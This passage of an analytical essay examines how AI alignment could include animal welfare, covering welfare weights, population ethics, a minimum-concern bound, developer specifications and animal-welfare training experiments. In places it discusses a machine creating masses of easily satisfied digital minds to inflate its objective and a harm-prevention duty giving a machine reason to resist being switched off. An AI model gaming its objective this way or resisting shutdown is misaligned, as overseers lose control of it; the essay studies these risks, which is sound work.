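Chickens' total claim exceeds humanity's once a chicken's weight rises above about 0.31. That threshold doesn't settle any particular conflict, because the two sides seldom have the same amount at stake. Suppose a reform would lower every person's welfare by 1 per cent of the human range and raise every chicken's by 10 per cent of the chicken range. The chickens' weighted gains would exceed the human losses at any weight above 0.031, so the reform would be justified at a weight of 0.11 but not at 0.0035.

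The totals become stranger when they include smaller animals. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* applies the assumptions behind the welfare ranges to much simpler organisms. It concludes that effects on nematodes, which are tiny worms, far outweigh those on humans, farmed animals and plants, and that effects on microorganisms are larger still. Soils contain about 400 quintillion nematodes, so if each counted for one fifty-billionth of a person, together they would count as much as all of humanity.

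Fischer reportedly thinks the method doesn't apply to silkworms or anything at least as simple. That seems sensible, but the weighted sum itself provides no reason to stop there. Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, but someone would still have to decide how small a chance is negligible.

### Keeping numbers from deciding everything

Some philosophers would count an animal for less even when it suffers as much as a person. In an example from Shelly Kagan that Dusel and Wieck cite, a mouse and a person are drowning and in equal pain, and it seems wrong to toss a coin to decide which to save. Kagan stipulates that both have the same interests at stake, but it is hard to picture the case without thinking of the years the person would lose. Rethink Priorities considers it very hard to defend counting animals for less in this way.

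Another suggestion is to set the weights by public survey or deliberation. This would give people a say in how the machine treats animals, but the weight given to a hen's interests would again depend on how people feel about hens.

Designers could keep animals from outweighing people by capping the animals' combined weight. If they capped chickens at a fifth of humanity's total, each of the 27 billion chickens would count for about 0.06 of a person. But if farmers then doubled their flocks, each chicken would count for half as much, and the machine would have less reason to protect any of them.

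Replacing the plain sum with a rule that favours the worst off wouldn't reduce animals' claim either. Dusel and Wieck report that Oscar Horta and Catia Faria both conclude that such rules would give animals priority, because animals usually fare worse than people. Faria expects a considerable shift of resources towards animals.

Rights avoid the problem because they don't require adding claims together. Ziesche observes that people with very different values have agreed on universal human rights, and he suggests an AI that respects the rights of both humans and animals. If a hen has a right not to be caged, it doesn't matter how many villagers would save money on eggs. Likewise, a person's right to life would hold against the interests of any number of nematodes. Ziesche thinks such an AI would largely preserve the world as it is, though he hopes for more. But how much it would preserve depends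 on which rights animals get, since even a modest right against confinement would close most of the world's egg farms.

Proportional voice would divide decisions among the parties in proportion to their total weight. Suppose there are 100 plots of land, and each could raise the welfare of either every person or every chicken by the same small fraction of their welfare range. A machine that maximized the weighted sum of welfare would give all 100 plots to people if a chicken's weight were 0.30, and all 100 to chickens if it were 0.31. Under proportional voice, chickens would get 49 plots in the first case and 50 in the second. At a weight of 0.0035, they would get one plot, whereas maximizing the sum would give them none.

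A small error has only a small effect, which is an advantage when estimates vary as much as these do. But the machine would sometimes have to choose the option with the lower total, and proportional voice doesn't solve the nematode problem. If each nematode counted for even a billionth of a person, nematodes would get nearly all the land.

### Predators and wild animals

Animals' interests also conflict with one another, since a fox can't live without killing other animals. Animals kill thousands of people every year, and Ziesche finds it unthinkable that combining human and animal values could reconcile the two sides.

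He notes that few people object to rescuing a trapped animal or treating a sick one. The philosopher David Pearce goes much further with his "Abolitionist Project", which would use genetic engineering and other technology to end suffering in animals and humans. Critics of large interventions in nature warn of unintended effects on ecosystems. Ziesche suggests that advanced AI might find ways to carry out Pearce's project. In his view, preventing predation would also stop animals from killing people, and AI might develop drugs for pain from other causes.

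The weighted sum can easily give the wrong answer about predators if the machine doesn't account for how the ecosystem works. Suppose a fox gains 20 units of welfare from a year of life and kills 50 rabbits, each of which loses 1 unit. The total is −30, so the machine would rank a world without the fox higher. But if 40 more rabbits starved in the fox's absence, each losing 2 units, the total without the fox would be −80, and the machine should leave the fox alone.

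Moret's proposal, sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, would follow the extrapolated wishes of all sentient beings, so he has to address predators. He answers that the prey's wishes would count too. This works in the fox example, where the rabbits' loss of 50 outweighs the fox's gain of 20. It also means that a predator may lose its way of life even though its wishes count. Moret admits that he can't rule out a bad result, but he thinks the risk is far smaller than that of leaving the victims out, and that no proposal could offer complete certainty.

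A machine whose only goal was to minimize animal suffering could achieve it by painlessly killing every animal. Ziesche warns against this and proposes giving animals' self-preservation a critical weight. That should prevent the killing, but it might not prevent extinction, because the machine could stop more animals from being born without threatening the self-preservation of any living one. Counting pleasure as well as suffering would help only if most wild animals' lives contained more pleasure than suffering, and Moret and Tse both doubt that they do.

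### Beings who do not exist yet

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, but a capable machine can influence who comes into existence. If the machine maximizes the total welfare of everyone who will ever live, it should breed more hens whenever their lives are even slightly better than nothing, and it may kill them as long as others take their place. Animal ethicists call this the logic of the larder. Dusel and Wieck found that some economists avoid this conclusion by assuming that farm animals' welfare is always negative.

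The danger is greater if the machine can design the newcomers. Moret considers a rule that the machine should satisfy, as far as possible, the extrapolated wishes of everyone expected to exist after it acts. The machine could then create enormous numbers of digital minds that want something trivial, and their wishes would outweigh those of all existing people and animals. It could do something similar by breeding hens that want only grain.

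Moret proposes a different rule. At each moment, the machine does what would best fulfil the extrapolated wishes of the beings who exist then. Once new beings exist, it includes their wishes and decides again.

Suppose the machine could create 1,000 easily satisfied minds, each adding 1 to the total, but doing so would take 2 from each of the 100 villagers. The machine would create them under the first rule, because the gain of 1,000 exceeds the loss of 200. It wouldn't under Moret's rule, which counts only the villagers' loss. Moret's rule therefore removes the machine's own incentive to create such minds.

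Existing beings might still want to create new minds. Moret expects their extrapolated wishes to guard against this, because they would know that the newcomers' wishes will also count and could outweigh everyone else's. But some of them could exploit this. If 51 villagers want a dam and 49 oppose it, the 51 could secure their majority permanently by having the machine create 1,000 minds that love dams. Moret wants the machine to act on wishes that cohere, which might block such a divisive plan, but he doesn't specify how much agreement that requires. The rule also doesn't help if someone other than the machine creates the minds. For example, a company that sold a trillion contented digital pets would add the wishes of a trillion beings to the machine's objective.

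For farm animals, the main weakness is that the machine counts only the interests of animals that already exist. Suppose a farmer is planning a shed for chicks that will hatch next month, and a better shed would cost 1 unit more but be worth 5 to the chicks. The machine builds the worse shed unless someone who already exists cares enough about the chicks. After they hatch, their 5 units count, but rebuilding now costs 10, so the machine leaves the shed as it is. Meat chickens may live for only five or six weeks, and the machine counts only one flock at a time, so the worse shed could remain in use for decades, even though the benefit to two or three flocks would justify rebuilding it.

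Moret accepts that the machine might begin something that leads to great suffering, such as spreading life to other planets, if existing beings wanted it to. He thinks it would almost certainly prevent the suffering once the victims existed and their wishes counted. This is less convincing if the victims are many light years away or if the harm is hard to undo.

Visak's prior-existence view, one of the rules that Dusel and Wieck review, could fix the problem with the shed. Under it, the machine counts everyone who already exists or will exist whatever it decides. The chicks would count from the start, because some chicks will hatch whichever shed the farmer builds, but minds that exist only if the machine creates them would not count. Taken strictly, though, the view gives the machine no reason to avoid creating beings whose lives would be miserable.

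### Moret's doubts about his own proposal

Moret isn't sure that anyone should try to build such a machine, partly because an error, such as misjudging the suffering of digital minds, could do more harm in a more inclusive system.

Suppose the inclusive system is worth 100 if it works and −100 if it fails, while a system that counts only humans is worth 60 or −20. If both have the same probability p of failing, their expected values are 100 − 200p and 60 − 80p, so the inclusive system is better only if p is below one-third. If the wishes of squirrels and digital minds were harder to extrapolate than those of people, the inclusive system would be more likely to fail than the human-only one, and its probability of failing would have to be even lower for it to be the better choice.

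Moret also worries about a backlash that leaves animals worse off. This worry applies when several parties have to agree on the values of a single superintelligent system and some of them strongly prefer to count only humans. He still thinks it is worth working out how much better a system that also counts non-humans would be, because anyone who has to compromise needs to know how much they are giving up.

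## A minimum level of concern for animals

Russell's machine gives animals no direct weight, while Moret's would follow the wishes of every sentient being. Moret isn't sure anyone should take that risk. Under a middle course, the machine would still work for people but would have to avoid harming animals if that placed little burden on people. Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Singer defended this minimum level of concern in *AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*.

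### The argument for basic concern

The argument has four premises:

1. Current proposals make AI systems follow human intentions, preferences or values, and largely disregard animals.
2. Systems built this way pose significant risks to animals, both soon and in the long term.
3. People should prevent harm to animals when doing so doesn't involve significant costs.
4. Developers could give AI systems a basic level of concern for animals, and this would greatly reduce the harm.

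Tse and colleagues conclude that there are strong moral reasons to give AI systems at least a basic level of concern.

The third premise is much weaker than the principle of equal consideration that Singer and Tse defended in 2022. Someone who thinks a hen matters a thousandth as much as a person can still accept that nobody should hurt her for a trivial benefit. The premise resembles a principle from Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief, that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant.

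The fourth premise is harder to judge because the biggest harms to animals are profitable. A rule that makes an exception whenever the cost is significant won't prevent many of those harms.

*Why current language models should align* (2026), by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, distinguishes three levels of concern. At the strongest level, AI systems would accept significant losses elsewhere to spare any sentient being. At the basic level, which the group takes from Tse and colleagues, they would avoid causing significant suffering when they can do so without significant sacrifice. For example, a self-driving car would change its route to spare animals if the detour had almost no downside. The weakest level covers only how a system talks about animals, such as whether it trivializes their suffering.

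*AI Alignment* describes the basic level as preventing harm, while Animal Ethics describes it as avoiding causing harm. This difference matters because, as with the limits on conduct discussed earlier, only a duty to prevent harm gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off.

### A bound or a small weight

There are two natural ways to include a minimum level of concern for animals in an assistance game. Let H(a) be the payoff to people from an action a, including any concern they have for animals, and let D(a) be the harm the action does to animals.

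With a bound, the machine first finds the highest H it can achieve, called H*. It then rules out every action for which H(a) is below H* − k, where k is the most that people can be asked to give up, and takes the least harmful of the actions that remain. With a small fixed weight m, it maximizes

H(a) − mD(a)

The table compares the two with Russell's machine for k = 0.5 and m = 0.1, when nobody cares about the animals concerned.

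| Kinder option | Cost to people | Harm avoided | Russell's machine | Bound | Small weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equally cheap sheds | 0 | 1 | Picks either shed | Picks the kinder shed | Picks the kinder shed |
| A detour round migrating toads | 0.2 | 1 | Drives on | Takes the detour | Drives on |
| A pesticide that spares fish | 2 | 100 | Buys the cheap one | Buys the cheap one | Buys the kinder one |
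| An end to cages across a country | 50 | 400 | Keeps cages | Keeps cages | Keeps cages |

The bound protects the toads but not the fish, even though there are many more fish. The weight does the reverse, because it depends on how much harm is at stake. The bound is therefore attractive to anyone worried that nematodes could outweigh people by sheer number, since no single decision can make people worse off by more than 0.5, however many nematodes there are.

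But a machine makes many decisions. If people lose 0.5 from each of a thousand decisions, they lose 500 in total, which is too much to call a minimum. Critics of Singer's 1972 essay raised a similar problem, since someone who gives up a little for each person in need may end up giving up nearly everything. Designers could instead limit the total loss to people each year. A limit of 2.5 would allow the pesticide and two detours, which together spare animals 102 units of harm at a loss to people of 2.4. The machine would also have a reason to look for the ways of sparing animals that involve the least loss to people.

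Someone must also decide whether the limit applies to the cost for each person or to the total. In the village with one hen, her cage saves 0.2 in total but only 0.002 for each villager. A reform that cost everyone on Earth one cent would be trivial for each person but would cost about $80 million in total. The third premise seems most compelling when no individual loses much, but companies and governments usually budget by the total.

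Any measure designers choose gives people a reason to misreport. A householder who would rather keep her 40 cents can tell the machine she can't spare them, and an egg company can describe any change to its sheds as a significant cost. Under Russell's design, the householder has no such reason, because the machine already buys whatever suits her best.

### Whether it cares more than people do

In the egg example, buying free-range leaves the householder worse off by 2 − θ dollars, where θ is what the hens' freedom is worth to her. If the minimum lets the machine leave her up to 50 cents worse off per carton, it acts differently from Russell's machine only when θ is between 1.5 and 2. Below that range both machines buy caged eggs, and above it both buy free-range.

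This range is narrow, but it includes the case where the machine has no information about her beyond its prior. The average θ in that case was 1.6, so free-range eggs would cost her 40 cents on average, and a machine with the minimum would buy them from the start.

The range also changes with prices. If free-range eggs cost only 40 cents more, the minimum would require them even for a householder with a θ of 0. Anima International expects future AI to offer several ways of producing meat with less suffering or none, including meat grown from cells and animal bodies without brains. Russell's machine would not choose such a product if it cost slightly more and the buyer didn't care about animals. A machine with the minimum would choose it once the price difference became small enough, so the same rule, which does little for farm animals today, could help them a great deal later.

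Russell objected that such machines would care more about animals than people do. That is true for the householder with a θ of 1.6. But most people might accept the minimum as a rule for machines, in which case it is less clear whose preferences the machines would be overruling.

Suppose 80 of the 100 villagers would each give up 0.0022 to live in a village that doesn't cage hens, and the other 20 would give up nothing. Forgoing the cage would lose each villager 0.002, so the 80 vote for a rule against it and win by 80 to 20. A machine that adds up everyone's preferences would still build the cage, because the 80 value the rule at 0.176 in total and the cage saves the village 0.2. It would take 91 such villagers to change its decision. A machine that followed the rule would give the hen more weight than she gets in the village's summed preferences, as the majority voted for it to do.

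Only the 20 now have grounds for the objection. They lose 0.002 each, and most laws leave somebody that much worse off. Russell could also accommodate the rule within his own design. Votes and laws are behaviour in his sense, so his machine might infer that people want machines to follow the rules they vote for. The two designs would then act alike for as long as people kept the rule.

The minimum and human preferences would diverge again if people stopped accepting the minimum. If people can repeal it, Russell's objection has very little force, but hens still depend on human concern. If developers made it permanent, the objection would regain its full force once most people no longer wanted the minimum.

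It is uncertain whether most people accept this minimum. The difference between the American votes on cages and the Swiss vote on factory farming could reflect a public accepting a modest minimum but rejecting anything more demanding, though it may have as much to do with differences between the campaigns and the countries.

### Whether basic is enough

Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker objected in a 2026 commentary that a basic level of concern is sometimes too little. Small adjustments could remove much of the harm a general chatbot does to animals, because most of its work has nothing to do with them. But everything a chicken shed's control system does affects chickens, and the changes that would help them most, such as more space or slower-growing breeds, cost the farmer money. A rule limited to cheap changes might therefore do too little, because the system could still run a conventional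 shed very efficiently.

Tse and colleagues replied the same year that they had pragmatic reasons for emphasizing a basic level of concern in language models and hadn't meant it as a principled limit. They agreed that the right degree of concern depends on what a system is for, and argued that taking animals' interests seriously requires developers to go beyond the basic level as doing so becomes feasible and desirable.

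The reply answers Coghlan and Parker, but it makes the minimum harder to present as a compromise. Someone who accepts a k of 0.5 because it is small may object on learning that its proponents hope to raise it. The proponents could fairly respond that each increase would need its own argument, and that a society that had lived with the first step would be better able to judge the next.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) goes beyond a minimum level of concern. It holds that AI systems must explicitly weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals, using structured assessments of animals' physical and mental condition. This is a much larger task than looking for ways to avoid harm at little loss to people, because it requires the comparisons between species that the published welfare ranges are meant to provide. A bound requires only an estimate of what people lose and a ranking of the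 options by harm.

### What developers and regulators have written

Designers would write the minimum themselves and add it to whatever the machine learns from people, which would restore a little of the freedom they had under the standard model. Some methods of training language models already have a place for such an addition. In constitutional training, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using written principles. In feedback training, the raters follow written guidelines. In deliberative alignment, developers teach a model their rules and train it to reason about them before it answers. Animal Ethics argues that each method could include animals without any new technique, by changing only the content of the principles, guidelines or rules.

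*AI Alignment* recommends low-cost policies to companies and governments. Animal Ethics' own recommendations include independent audits of how AI affects animals, tests designed to elicit harmful recommendations, and explicit provisions on animals in AI regulation.

One developer, Anthropic, has already included animals in its principles. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its model Claude to have. As Animal Ethics points out, the document refers to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings". The phrase doesn't make animals' welfare depend on whether a user cares about it, so on paper their welfare has direct weight, though the phrase doesn't specify how much. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. The constitution puts support for human oversight ahead of Claude's other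 values, much as Nayebi's design ranks deference above the task.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), is closer to an assistance game. It set out to prevent "serious harm to users or others" as part of a mission to benefit all of humanity. It framed its red lines, which no instruction can remove, in terms of human safety and human rights. Its core is what OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply when several conflict. These instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users, not from animals.

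OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five core values in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Another of the five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social norms. An order for eggs affects a hen, so a generous reader could include her, and norms against cruelty would protect her to some extent. But norms give her only indirect weight, which comes from society at large rather than the user.

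In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and finds the red lines unchanged. Previously, only OpenAI could override the principle that models should control and communicate their side effects, but now users can too. This matters for animals because their suffering is usually a side effect of something else. Mowshowitz also quotes a passage under which the model should consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences" but leave the decision to the user. A model that followed this could tell a user that the cheap eggs come from caged hens, and still buy them if told to.

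*Which types of AI alignment research* doubts that a constitution of written principles would influence a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. It still favours including non-human welfare in constitutions, partly because this is easy and may lead AI companies' employees to think about the subject.

European AI guidelines and laws have been inconsistent about mentioning animals. The expert group that dropped one passage on animals from its draft guidelines kept others. *AI Ethics Guidelines* quotes the final 2019 version, under which developers should consider the "safety risk to the environment or to animals". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes environmental protection among its objectives but doesn't mention animals. In 2025, an expert group wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI models to help companies comply with the Act. The code lists risks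 to "non-human welfare" as an example of a systemic risk that companies should identify. The group added the phrase after people asked for animals to be included.

The code treats harm to animals as a risk even when it doesn't harm people. But the code is voluntary, and although it directs companies to look for this risk, it doesn't specify how much weight a model should give it. A company could follow this part of the code and conclude that its chatbot poses no systemic risk to hens, even if the chatbot continued to recommend eggs from caged hens.

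### How language models treat animals

In *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals*, published in Nautilus, Tse and Singer report some improvement. In November 2025, they asked ChatGPT about the ethics of a fish farmer who poisons a neighbour's fish farm. Unlike earlier models, it listed the suffering and death of the fish among the issues. This is one prompt, but larger tests also suggest that models can recognize concern for animals.

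*Speciesism in AI* (2025) introduced a set of 1,003 test items and found that models reliably detected speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. In trade-offs, the models were more likely than human participants to save one person over several animals. They also often rationalized harm to farmed animals while refusing to do so for other animals, as one would expect from systems that learn from people.

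Training can also leave a model with less regard for animals than people have. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* measured how much mind three small models attributed to various beings, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models gave animals an average of 4.04, while 500 people gave them 6.25. When the researchers disabled the part of the models' safety training that makes them refuse harmful requests, the score for animals rose to 5.59. They think that training models not to claim consciousness may have also led them to attribute less mind to others.

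This is a problem for indirect weight. Russell's argument assumes that a machine will pick up whatever concern people have, but these models lost some of that concern, apparently as a side effect of a safety measure unrelated to animals. All three models were small, and developers have since built more capable ones, so the size of the loss may be different now.

Benchmarks specifically for animal welfare are recent. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes the first Animal Harm Benchmark, from 2025, which tested how models' text might contribute to harming animals, for instance by misinforming people. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* replaced it with a test of how well models reason about animals along several dimensions.

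A high score on the newer test doesn't show that a model meets even a basic standard of concern for animals. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* found that Qwen3-32B scored 0.79, close to the highest score observed, even though it often treats the use of animals as normal without reflecting on it.

### Training a model to care

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes the most detailed attempt to train concern for animals into a model. The study measured the results with a related benchmark, using 26 questions on subjects such as farming, city planning and imaginary species. A second language model marked each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 dimensions applied. One dimension, whether the answer offers less harmful alternatives "when such options involve little additional cost", is close to the minimum itself.

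Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained one on about 3,000 documents resembling institutional reports and the other on questions paired with compassionate answers. The documents presented it as established that helpful AI systems develop empathy for non-human beings and that taking welfare into account leads to better results, but they contained no instruction to care about animals. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary instruction-following training unrelated to animals.

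| Samples of unrelated training | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead fell from 36 points to half a point after 5,000 samples and was no longer statistically significant. Commercial developers use far more samples than that, so concern added this way would probably need to be protected during the later stages of training or added after them.

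The initial lead may also overstate the documents' effect. The first copy was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text as the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents and also scored the answers, so it may have given higher scores to answers that matched their style. Documents that two other models wrote from the same templates led to lower scores. Nobody has yet checked the scoring against human experts.

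A score also doesn't measure concern alone, because models evidently gain points just by getting better at answering questions. Unrelated training raised the second copy's score from 40.4 to 51.7 per cent, and raised the score of a version of the model that had never learned to follow instructions from 10.2 to between 17 and 20 per cent. The copy trained on documents scored slightly lower than the other on the dimension about low-cost alternatives, although it scored higher overall.

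The content of the documents may also be a weakness. They associated kindness to animals with efficiency and success, which gives a model little guidance when these conflict, as in the egg shop, where the kinder carton costs $2 more. *Assert, don't describe* recommends nearly the opposite approach. Its experiments on the wording of training text favoured asserting a moral position outright over describing a scene neutrally, and some ways of writing reduced models' compassion for animals. A model's concern could therefore rise or fall with the prose style of its training data, without anyone having chosen a value for m or k.

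Two other results are more encouraging, because a minimum level of concern for animals is supposed to leave the AI's service to people intact. Training on the animal documents increased the model's compassion towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned, and this increase survived later training. The training also did not significantly change the model's results on tests of power-seeking or willingness to accept correction. However, those tests did not include the situation that causes trouble in the off-switch game, where a person orders the model to stop something that would help animals.
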